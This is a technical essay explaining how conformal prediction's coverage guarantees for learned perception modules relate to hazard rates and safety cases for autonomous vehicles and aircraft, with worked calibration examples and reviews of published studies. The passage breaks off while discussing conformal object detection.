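# From prediction-set coverage to system hazard rates

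## Prediction sets, coverage and hazard rates explained

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, and guarantees how often that set contains the true answer. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and assumes little about the data, so engineers have adopted it for vehicles, robots and aircraft that depend on learned components. A module is one learned component of a system, such as an object detector or a trajectory predictor. With conformal prediction, it passes on a prediction set instead of a single answer. Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true answer. Miscoverage, written α, is the permitted probability that it does not, so α = 0.01 means 99% coverage.

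Safety engineers work with hazard rates. A hazard is a behaviour or state of the whole system that leads to harm when the circumstances are bad enough. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows the automotive safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF and gives the example of a car that starts a left turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop. The hazard rate is the expected number of hazardous events per hour, per kilometre or per encounter. An encounter is one complete episode in which harm could occur, such as one approach to one pedestrian.

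A safety case is the document used to defend a hazard rate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Carmakers now need one. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach.

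### Two claims that look alike

The claims "the detector's set contains the pedestrian 99% of the time" and "the vehicle hits a pedestrian at most once in 10,000 hours" differ in event, unit and population. A set can leave out a pedestrian without a collision following. The first claim gives a share of predictions, while the second gives a number of collisions per hour. The 99% refers to images with a pedestrian in them, but the hours include driving on empty motorway.

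Salay and colleagues found this gap in an earlier safety-case template for autonomous systems. The template's sample claim about the vehicle was "at most 89 crashes per million miles driven", and its sample claim about a module was that it correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not connect the module's performance to the crash rate.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how wide the gap between coverage and hazard rate can be. Suppose a car meets five pedestrians an hour, and each stays in view for 40 camera frames. In 10,000 hours that makes 50,000 encounters and two million frames. At 99% coverage, the set leaves out the pedestrian in about 20,000 frames, while the target allows one collision over the same period. With the same coverage, those misses could fall on isolated frames, where the next frame may correct nearly all of them,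 or fill about 500 whole encounters, in which the set never contains the pedestrian.

Even a safety guarantee can cover a different population from the one a hazard rate describes. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before an aircraft exceeds a limit on lateral acceleration. They calibrated it on 50 simulated trajectories that became unsafe, and the guarantee bounds the share of such trajectories in which the warning fails to come in time, not the rate of these failures per flight hour. With α = 0.1, if a manoeuvre turns unsafe once in 200 flights, the bound is one missed or late warning in 2,000 flights. If it turns unsafe once in 20 flights, the bound for the same monitor is one in 200. Calculating a rate per flight therefore requires a separate estimate of how often flights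 become unsafe.

### Building a prediction set from 19 cases

The version of the method in general use is split conformal prediction, which splits the data into one set for training the model and another for calibrating it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short recipe, which can be worked through by hand on a small example.

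Suppose a trained module estimates the distance to a pedestrian. The engineer picks a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the module's output. Here it is the absolute error in metres. The engineer computes this score for each case in a calibration set of n held-out cases with known true distances. Let n = 19, and let the sorted scores run from 0.1 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1, followed by 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.9.

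The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For α = 0.1 the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 2.4 metres. When the module next estimates 30 metres, the prediction set is every distance whose score would be at most 2.4 metres, which is the interval from 27.6 to 32.4 metres. For α = 0.05 the threshold is the 19th smallest score, and the interval widens to 26.1–33.9 metres.

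The new pedestrian's true distance has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the prediction set if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they could be reordered without changing their joint probability. If no two of the 20 scores (19 from calibration and one new) are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks. It is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 18 smallest of the 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the module, the shape of its errors or the physics of the scene.

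Because of that generality, even a bad module reaches 90% coverage, but only with enormous sets. A planner that receives "somewhere between 2 and 60 metres" can do little except brake. Coverage therefore has to be judged together with set size.

Exchangeability is also easier to assume than to achieve. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but summer calibration data and winter driving are not, and 19 consecutive frames of a single approach are closer to one case than to 19. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, calibrated a learned safety estimate on simulated trajectories and took one random state from each, which keeps neighbouring states out of the calibration set. They also acknowledged that the calibrated system acts differently from the one that generated the data and so visits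 different states, a problem that this sampling does not solve.

### What the guarantee averages over

The 90% in the example is marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all inputs and over the random draw of the calibration set. Both averages can be misleading in safety work.

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate how coverage averages over inputs with two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Sets that always contain the right answer for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage. Similarly, a detector with 99% coverage could miss every pedestrian of a kind that makes up 1% of the total. The method cannot in general guarantee 99% coverage for every input, but the marginal guarantee does limit the share of inputs that can have a high miss rate. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives limits of this sort from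 Markov's inequality, an elementary bound on how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean. If the miss rate averages 1%, at most 10% of inputs can have a miss rate of 10% or more, though those inputs may be the dangerous ones.

Averaging over the calibration set is harder to notice. A manufacturer calibrates once, ships the threshold and lives with it. Calibration-conditional coverage is the coverage that this one threshold achieves on future cases. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, it follows a known law across possible calibration sets, the Beta distribution

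coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), with l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

where the brackets now mean rounding down. The law arises because only ranks matter, so one can treat the scores as uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n such numbers has a Beta distribution. The marginal guarantee fixes roughly the mean of this distribution and leaves its spread alone. For the 19 cases above with α = 0.1, the law is Beta(18, 2). Its mean is 90%, but about one calibration set in twelve yields a threshold that covers less than 80% of future cases.

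More calibration data narrows the spread in coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because at α = 0.1 the resulting coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. That number works less well for small α. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the miss rate follows Beta(10, 991), and for one calibration set in twenty it exceeds about 1.6%, more than 50% above the nominal 1%. At α = 0.1 the corresponding figure is about 11.6%, a much smaller relative overshoot. The relative error depends on nα, roughly the number of calibration cases beyond the threshold, which for n = 1,000 is 100 at α = 0.1 but only 10 at α = 0.01.

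A large fleet does not solve this problem, because all vehicles running one software release share one threshold, and an unlucky calibration draw affects them all. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the distribution of observed coverage as a Beta-Binomial, which combines variation from the calibration draw with variation from the individual cases. For a million independent predictions with n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the expected number of misses is about 10,000. The standard deviation of that count is about 100 from the individual cases and about 3,100 from the calibration draw. With more driving, the variation from individual cases shrinks relative to the expected number of misses, but the variation from calibration does not.

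Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared a controller using the ordinary marginal threshold with one using a threshold corrected for randomness in the calibration set. Their simulated car follows another whose braking is random, and the conformal threshold sets how much braking the controller must allow for. In each of 10,000 trials, they drew a new calibration set of 10,000 accelerations and held it fixed while the car drove. A trial passed if, starting from a safe state, the car stayed safe for the next ten time steps at least 80% of the time, and they required 85% of trials to pass. With the marginal threshold, 52.23% passed. This is about what one would expect, because the Beta distribution of coverage is nearly symmetric around its target, so close to half of all calibration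 sets fall short. With the corrected threshold, 99.97% passed. The correction raised the average braking allowed for from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s², still far below the true worst case of 8 m/s².

The fix is to aim for an average miss rate lower than α. One chooses a confidence level 1 − δ and sets the threshold so that the miss rate stays below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. For n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Beta law gives the 996th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 991st, which halves the average miss rate to about 0.5%.

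Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage, but the stronger guarantee of calibration-conditional coverage requires independent cases from a single distribution. Without that assumption, the quantiles of the calibration scores may not converge to the true quantiles.

### How many cases a small α requires

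In the 19-case example, α = 0.01 calls for the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every distance. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, derive the minimum n for a finite threshold. The rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must not exceed n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. Having 95% confidence that the particular calibration set used gives a miss rate of at most α requires about three times as many scores. This follows from the Beta law, under which the miss rate exceeds α with probability (1−α)ⁿ when the threshold is the largest calibration score.

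| Permitted miscoverage α | Cases for a finite threshold | Cases for 95% confidence in one calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These are minimums, and with so few cases the threshold is the worst error in the data, which may make the sets too large to use. The number of cases needed also depends on the formula. Lindemann and colleagues give a convenient correction, which Lee and colleagues also used, that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the quantile level. At α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this correction needs more than about 15,000 cases to give a finite threshold, while the exact Beta calculation needs 299. A second formula in the survey, suited to small α, needs about 1,700. The exact Beta calculation is therefore the better choice when data are scarce.

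### Two routes to a hazard rate

One way to get from coverage to a hazard rate is to combine the guarantees of individual modules. The engineer calibrates each module and shows that the planner acts safely for every value in the prediction set, so harm can occur only if at least one set omits the true value. By the union bound, the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so adding the modules' miscoverage rates gives an upper bound on the probability of harm per encounter. Labelled cases for a single module are relatively easy to collect, but the argument holds only if the claim about the planner is true.

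The other way is to calibrate the whole system. The engineer runs complete encounters, records a system-level loss for each, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the system until a bound on that loss holds. Conformal risk control is one method for this. It requires no separate proof about the planner, but each encounter counts as only one case toward the minimum sample size. In the earlier example, one collision in 10,000 hours meant one in 50,000 encounters. A finite threshold at that level requires 49,999 independent encounters, about as many as the car meets in 10,000 hours.

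Tabbara and colleagues combine the two. They first calibrate a learned estimate of how safe the next state is, and hand control to a backup policy whenever the calibrated lower bound reaches zero. Because switching changes which states the system visits, they do not base the final claim on the module's coverage. Instead, they run the finished controller from fresh starting states, record how close each whole trajectory came to failure, and calibrate again on those margins. This gives a probability of failure per trajectory. Converting it to an hourly rate also requires the number of such trajectories in an hour of operation.

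## State the hazard and trace how a wrong prediction leads to it

Before combining module guarantees into a hazard rate, an engineer needs to write down the steps by which a module error leads to harm. This comes before calibration because it determines which errors count. For example, a detector that loses a stopped car for a tenth of a second does no damage, but one that loses it for two seconds may cause a crash.

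Salay and colleagues criticised an earlier template for not tracing how a wrong prediction leads to a hazard. They then published their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It applies to modules that perceive the surroundings, such as object detectors, and bounds the probability of one severe event, a crash caused by a misperception.

### Working backward from the crash

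The engineer starts from a crash, identifies what the car did to cause it, and works out which module errors would make the car do that. In the left-turn example, the detector can make the car pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle by missing that vehicle or by misjudging its position or speed. One wrong frame is rarely enough, so the engineer uses analysis and simulation to find the sequences of wrong frames that would make the car pull out.

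Salay and colleagues call the result a hazardous misperception pattern. It pairs a scenario, in which a particular wrong move by the car ends in a crash, with the set of error sequences that would cause that move. The scenario fixes the traffic situation and the reactions of other road users. A stretch of driving matches the pattern if the scenario lasts for the whole stretch and one of the error sequences occurs within it. The safety argument leaves out harmless errors, such as briefly overlooking a distant car.

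The dangerous error sequences depend on the oncoming car's speed. If the car is faster, the crash is more severe and fewer missed frames may be enough to cause it. To cover several levels of severity, the engineer repeats the argument for each level, with its own scenario and error sequences.

An engineer can trace a wrong prediction to a hazard only if they can predict how the downstream software will react to it. This is usually possible with a tracker and a rule-based planner. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands has no detector output, so the engineer can't define a miss and can trace the hazard back only as far as the vehicle's behaviour.

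### Three factors and a residual

For one pattern, the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash of this kind is a product of three factors:

P(crash and pattern) = P(crash | error sequence and scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(scenario).

Engineers can estimate the crash rate, P(crash | error sequence and scenario), by injecting the errors into simulated drives. Setting it to 1 is always safe and often simpler. P(scenario) is the exposure, or how often the situation arises. It comes from the vehicle's hazard analysis and barely depends on the module, unless the vehicle avoids places where the module is weak, such as busy roads. P(error sequence | scenario) is the factor that changes when engineers retrain the module. A conformal guarantee could supply it, provided the coverage holds within the scenario and not just on average over all driving.

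The product is the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the factors are independent. Adding the patterns gives the bound for the whole module:

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …,

where each numbered γ is the bound for one pattern and γ_res is a residual term for crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues treat the total as a risk budget, a permitted probability of failure that the engineer divides among the patterns. They keep the patterns from overlapping by splitting off any overlap as a pattern of its own. Leaving the overlap in would count some crashes twice, which makes the bound looser but not wrong.

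Each pattern also needs a claim that its error sequences are necessary for a crash. In a drive that fits the scenario but contains none of the listed sequences, the probability of a misperception-caused crash must be zero or negligible. If an engineer lists only missed detections for the left turn, for example, the product omits crashes caused by a wrong speed estimate, and the bound is too low. Engineers can support the claim by reasoning backward through the possible causes of the wrong move. They can also simulate random drives of the scenario and check that every crash contains a listed sequence. The residual term separately accounts for scenarios missing from the list.

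### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues did not calculate a crash rate for the left turn, but they give worked numbers for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car should brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop four metres short of the vehicle. It can brake at up to 2.86 m/s², so it has little extra braking available if it stops braking partway through.

In the paper's physical analysis and simulation, the shortest interruption that can cause a crash lasts 0.48 seconds. It begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle, and the car accelerates at 3.02 m/s² throughout. A hand calculation gives nearly the same limit. The car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s when the interruption begins. It is back up to 9.4 m/s when the interruption ends, with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop under its hardest braking.

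At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. The tracker also keeps an object until the detector has missed it for nine consecutive frames. A dangerous interruption therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, in an approach that lasts at most 55. The pattern includes every approach with 14 or more misses, consecutive or not. This is broader than necessary, because the tracker would bridge two separate runs of seven misses, but it lets the engineer count misses and ignore their order. Salay and colleagues don't know which of these approaches end in a crash, so they set the crash rate to 1.

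The researchers tested a lidar-based detector on frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, that showed a car ahead. The detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded frames, which had more than ten objects within 40 metres. Using the upper ends of the 99% confidence intervals for these rates, 6.7% and 11.0%, they calculated the binomial probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. They assumed that misses in different frames are independent, although they expect that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will miss it in every frame.

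The table compares their bound with the same calculation using the measured miss rates. Like their calculation, the hourly figures assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres.

| Step | Measured miss rates | Upper 99% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames, ordinary scenes | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Missed frames, crowded scenes | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| 14 or more misses in an approach, ordinary scenes | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
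| 14 or more misses in an approach, crowded scenes | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Crashes per approach, both kinds of scene | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Crashes per hour | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.008 |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 170 for the same detector. Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them, because the miss rate is very uncertain with only 67 frames. Requiring 14 misses magnifies this uncertainty, since the probability of 14 misses rises steeply with the probability of one.

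The 11.0% is too low because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is poor for three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level reaches 15.4%, which raises the bound to about one crash in eight hours. To lower the bound, an engineer would do better to collect a few thousand crowded frames than to retrain the detector.

### From frames to encounters to hours

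ISCaP gives its bound per state, which here is a tenth of a second of driving. The car covers 1.11 metres in that time and finishes one approach every 500 metres, so the exposure is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022 approaches per state. Multiplying by 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per state. An hour contains 36,000 states, so the bound is 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 125 hours. Counting approaches is more direct and gives the same figure, since a car driving at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour and 80 × 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ is 0.008. For comparison, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, put the rate that would match an average German driver at 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour.

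Multiplying a per-encounter rate by the number of encounters per hour gives an hourly rate. No fixed factor converts a per-frame rate to a per-encounter rate, because the result depends on whether the misses are scattered or fill whole encounters, as in the earlier pedestrian example.

The expected number of crashes is the sum of the crash probabilities of each encounter, even if the encounters are dependent. For example, if two encounters each have a 1% crash probability and are independent, the expected number of crashes is 0.02. If a shared cause means that either both encounters end in a crash or neither does, two crashes happen 1% of the time, so the expected number is still 0.02.

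Dependence changes how the crashes are distributed but not the hazard rate, which is an expected count. The chance of at least one crash is 1.99% in the independent case and 1% in the dependent case. For a fleet, the same hourly rate could mean crashes scattered over a year or dozens on the first foggy morning. A safety case that must also rule out mass failures therefore needs a separate claim about them.

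### Proving safety and disproving it

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) applies the same addition to a simpler case, a car that must brake for objects in its path. The expected number of collisions is the expected number of obstacles times the chance of hitting each one. With 0.01 obstacles per kilometre and a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting each, the car is expected to have 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre, or one in 100,000 kilometres.

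To see why this needs no independence, let N be the number of obstacles in a kilometre and suppose that the car hits any obstacle it meets with probability at most p. Then

expected collisions = Σ P(N ≥ i) × P(hit the i-th obstacle | N ≥ i) ≤ p × Σ P(N ≥ i) = p × E[N],

where the sums run over i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and E[N] is the expected number of obstacles. Nothing in the derivation restricts how one hit relates to the next. The value of p must, however, hold for the obstacles that the car really meets. If obstacles are more common in fog, and the detector is worse in fog, a test in clear weather gives a p that is too low.

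The two factors can come from separate studies, one of the roads and one of the perception system, so the manufacturer has to repeat only the perception study after retraining the detector. ISCaP has the same advantage, since a new detector changes the measured error rates but not the structure of the argument.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues also distinguish sufficient conditions for safety from necessary ones. Meeting a sufficient condition proves that a vehicle is safe. For instance, the vehicle meets the target if the upper bound on obstacles times the upper bound on p is less than the target. A safe vehicle must satisfy every necessary condition, so a vehicle that fails one is unsafe.

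Suppose the target is at most 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre and the road survey shows at least 0.005 obstacles per kilometre. To meet the target, the vehicle can hit at most one obstacle in 500. If the detector misses six of 300 representative obstacles for the entire approach, and the car has no other way of noticing them, the 95% lower limit on p, the probability of hitting an obstacle, is about 0.9%, more than four times the allowed value. With an obstacle frequency of 0.01 per kilometre, proving the vehicle safe requires showing that p is at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 obstacles without a hit. A few hundred cases can therefore be enough to reject a bad detector, without the larger study.

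ISCaP's bound of one crash in 125 hours is an upper limit, so it shows only that 1,546 test frames are too few to prove the car safe, not that the car is unsafe. ISCaP also deals with matters that the braking example leaves out. Salay and colleagues call that example idealised and point out that it ignores the environmental conditions that degrade perception. The example also has no counterpart to the 14 missed frames, so its chance of hitting an obstacle has to account for everything that happens between detector and brakes.

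### Crashes with correct perception

ISCaP assumes that every other component works as designed. Its sum therefore omits crashes in which the car correctly detects an oncoming vehicle but turns in front of it anyway.

Popov and colleagues modelled perception failures and failures of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car responds. Their modelled car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or on open road, whether it is driving faster than 15 m/s, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state. They assumed a range of failure rates and compared the results.

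With a perfect driving policy and a perception system that overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.001. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour spent responding to hazards, it was 0.012. With both kinds of failure combined, the probability depended almost entirely on the policy's failure rate on correctly detected hazards. In that experiment, an overlooked hazard could lead to an accident only if the policy then failed too, which was rare.

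Popov and colleagues describe the gap between the two results as two orders of magnitude, but the figures for serious accidents differ by a factor of 12. They also acknowledge that the inputs are on different scales, since one is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time.

A larger reservation is that, in the perception experiment, the car always detects an overlooked hazard after a short delay, and no accident can happen during that delay. The delay averages about 0.8 seconds for fast driving on open road. The published transition rates indicate how mild such an error is. At those rates, a car driving fast on open road has to brake for a hazard about 170 times an hour. If it spends only a tenth of the 9,100 hours that way, it meets about 155,000 hazards and overlooks about 155 of them. A serious-accident probability of 0.001 then means that at most about one overlooked hazard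 in 155,000 ends in a serious accident. The model leaves out the kind of error that ISCaP was designed to count, in which the detector never finds a particular pedestrian.

The comparison therefore suggests that policy errors can dominate the accident rate if perception errors are brief and the car usually recovers from them. It does not show that the driving policy matters more than perception in general. The location of the errors also matters. The same probability of overlooking a hazard added more serious accidents on open road than at intersections, but more minor, low-speed accidents at intersections. A hazard-rate argument needs a separate term for wrong decisions based on correct inputs, which lowering α does not reduce.

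### Scenarios that nobody listed

The most serious objection to this way of arguing concerns γ_res. Roads are an open world, where new vehicles, animals and habits keep appearing that are not on any list. To respond cautiously to something new, a module must detect that it is new. That requires an internal representation in which new things differ from familiar ones, and no known method guarantees this. On this view, any number for γ_res is a guess, so a sum that includes it proves nothing.

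Salay and colleagues suggest a way to estimate γ_res from crash data. Najm, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*, sorted crashes that American police reported in 2004 by what the vehicles were doing just before impact. Their 36 scenarios account for 99.4% of the reported crashes that involved at least one light vehicle. If an engineer builds patterns for all the scenarios in which misperception can cause a crash, the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for the estimate. Salay and colleagues assume that crashes by human drivers are a guide to crashes by automated vehicles and that only reported light-vehicle crashes matter.

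The first assumption is doubtful because software and people make different mistakes, and an automated car could crash in situations that human drivers handle without thinking. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so the engineer should convert it to a rate before adding it to the sum. At the human rate of 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, it corresponds to 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The engineer should not apply 0.6% to the automated car's own, lower total, because the share changes as cars improve. A car that avoided nine in ten crashes in the listed scenarios and none of the others would have about 5.7% of its crashes outside the list.

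Part of the objection concerns P(error sequence | scenario) rather than γ_res. A kangaroo in the lane may be new to the detector, but "obstacle ahead" is a familiar scenario with a known braking distance. A wide list of scenarios therefore keeps many unfamiliar cases out of γ_res. Unfamiliar objects can still be dangerous, because the measured error rate accounts for kangaroos only if the test data include them.

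The remaining risk, γ_res, can be measured, but this takes a lot of driving. If a fleet drives T hours without a crash outside the listed scenarios, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such crashes is about 3/T per hour. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes about three million hours without such a crash, and 10⁻⁸ takes 300 million. Even then, the limit applies only to the traffic in which the fleet drove. The 2004 crash reports predate shared electric scooters, and no amount of driving that year would have provided evidence about them. The objection is valid on this point, and a safety case can only state the roads and period for which its residual holds and revise the list when a vehicle reports a situation that does not fit it.

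Showing that a vehicle is unsafe does not require knowing γ_res. Since γ_res cannot be negative, a vehicle is unsafe if the lower bound on the total rate of its listed hazards exceeds the target, whatever unlisted hazards it may meet.

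## Make the score, the labels and the calibration data count dangerous errors

ISCaP's product requires the probability of a dangerous error sequence within a scenario, which a conformal threshold does not automatically provide. Calibration bounds how often a chosen score exceeds the threshold, based on the labels and mix of cases in the calibration data. If the score, the labels or the mix gives harmless and dangerous errors the same weight, the guarantee can hold even when the detector misses the objects that the car would hit.

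### Scoring errors by the braking they demand

Engineers usually score an object detector by how well its boxes overlap the true ones, or by how many pixels of margin a box needs to cover the object. Such measures penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for measuring the effort needed to avoid a collision.

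Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) applies to missed objects. It is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment of the miss. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking needed in one frame is

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, a car 10 metres ahead requires 4.2 m/s² and one 50 metres ahead requires 0.7 m/s². Kaul and colleagues call 4 m/s² or more critical. The formula measures R to the centre of the other car, so it is too lenient at short range. Subtracting half a car length raises the 4.2 to 6.0.

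False Speed Reduction (FSR) applies to phantoms, which are detections of objects that do not exist. It is the average braking a phantom requires, multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. One phantom car roughly 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and never required braking above 1.6 m/s², but its FSR was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h of lost speed.

Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is the smallest sideways acceleration that would avoid the collision. It is zero for a parked car that the vehicle will pass with enough clearance. In one scene, a detector missed a car in the same lane for 38 frames. MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s², but LEA was only about 0.5 m/s². A gentle lane change would therefore have been enough if the next lane was free, but LEA does not check for that.

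On two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the criticality thresholds. The table gives the nuScenes results for cars. Each error is a track, meaning one object over all the frames in which the detector got it wrong.

| Detector | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
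| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint but caused 50% more unnecessary braking, because its phantoms lasted longer. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms but the most critical misses, so it ranks first or last depending on which error matters more. Part of that difference may arise because Kaul and colleagues ignored boxes below the same confidence cut-off for all three detectors, although the detectors' confidence values are not comparable.

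Even most of the critical misses were probably harmless. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds at moderate accelerations. The check does not account for lanes or road edges, so 98% of missed objects pass it, including oncoming cars on the far side of the road. About 90% of the critical missed cars stayed more than 1.75 metres to the side of the car's path, and the median offset was above 20 metres. Only about 2% of all missed cars were both critical and in the car's path. A stricter check, which predicts a single path for each vehicle, passes 2% of missed objects but can exclude a collision that a later manoeuvre would cause.

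The rule for matching detections to objects adds more noise. A box 2.1 metres from the true position counts as a miss, although a planner might handle it well. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding failures worth studying, but warn that the metrics do not replace closed-loop tests, in which the car reacts to what it detects.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) also weights missed objects, multiplying how critical each object is by how severe the injuries from a collision would be. The worst missed object counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst four times. The paper then adds errors in lane detection to produce a safety score between 0 and 1. The score is convenient for comparing detectors, but it has no unit, so it cannot be used to calculate a hazard rate.

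### Objects that never receive a score

A different problem arises when the detector finds nothing, because there is then no box whose error can be measured. The results of an early study on railway signals, *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), therefore cover only detected signals. Andéol, Fel and colleagues wanted to assist train drivers on secondary lines, which lack in-cab signalling. They took 1,395 images from videos of French lines, labelled the signals by hand and used 700 of the images for calibration. They aimed for a margin that would make the predicted box contain the entire signal 90% of the time. The box contained the entire signal for 10.6% of detected signals without a margin, 92.1% with a fixed margin in pixels and 89.4% with a margin proportional to the size of the box.

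These percentages leave out every signal the detector missed, because calibration used only the errors between true boxes and the predicted boxes matched to them. If a detector finds 80% of signals and its enlarged boxes cover 92% of those, it covers about 74% of all signals, but the reported coverage is still 92%. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on matched boxes cannot deal with missed objects.

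The omission can even reverse a comparison between detectors, as *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) shows. On a larger set of 3,414 images, the researchers calibrated several detectors in two ways, both at a level of 10%. The first used matched pairs, as before. The second used whole images and counted a missed signal as an error unless an enlarged box happened to cover it.

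With matched pairs, a fine-tuned version of the detector YOLOv5m looked best because its boxes had to grow by a factor of only about 1.3 in width and height. On whole images, it was the worst of the three detectors that could reach the target, and its boxes had to grow by factors of 12 to 26. A box 20 pixels wide would become 240 to 520 pixels wide in an image 1,280 pixels wide. YOLOv5m had predicted few boxes, and although these were accurate, their margins had to stretch across much of the image to cover the signals it had missed.

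Two detectors without fine-tuning could not reach the 10% target at any margin, because on too many images they produced no box to enlarge. The researchers had fixed the confidence cut-off at 0.3 beforehand. A usable method has to calibrate this cut-off along with the margin.

### One budget for finding, placing and naming objects

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate three parameters: the confidence cut-off for keeping a box, the margin around each box, and the probability cut-off for including a class in the box's set of possible classes. Their method, Sequential Conformal Risk Control (SeqCRC), extends conformal risk control, which bounds the average of a chosen loss instead of the probability of a miss.

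The choice of loss determines what the guarantee means. For the confidence step, a strict loss is 1 whenever an image has fewer boxes than objects, and a milder one is the number of missing boxes divided by the number of objects. Neither depends on where the boxes are. For location, the box-wise loss is the share of objects that do not fit entirely inside their enlarged boxes, and the pixel-wise loss is the average share of an object's area left outside. The pixel-wise loss gives much smaller boxes, but its guarantee is weak for safety purposes. An average loss of 5% could mean that the boxes miss 5% of every pedestrian's area, or that they miss one pedestrian in 20 entirely.

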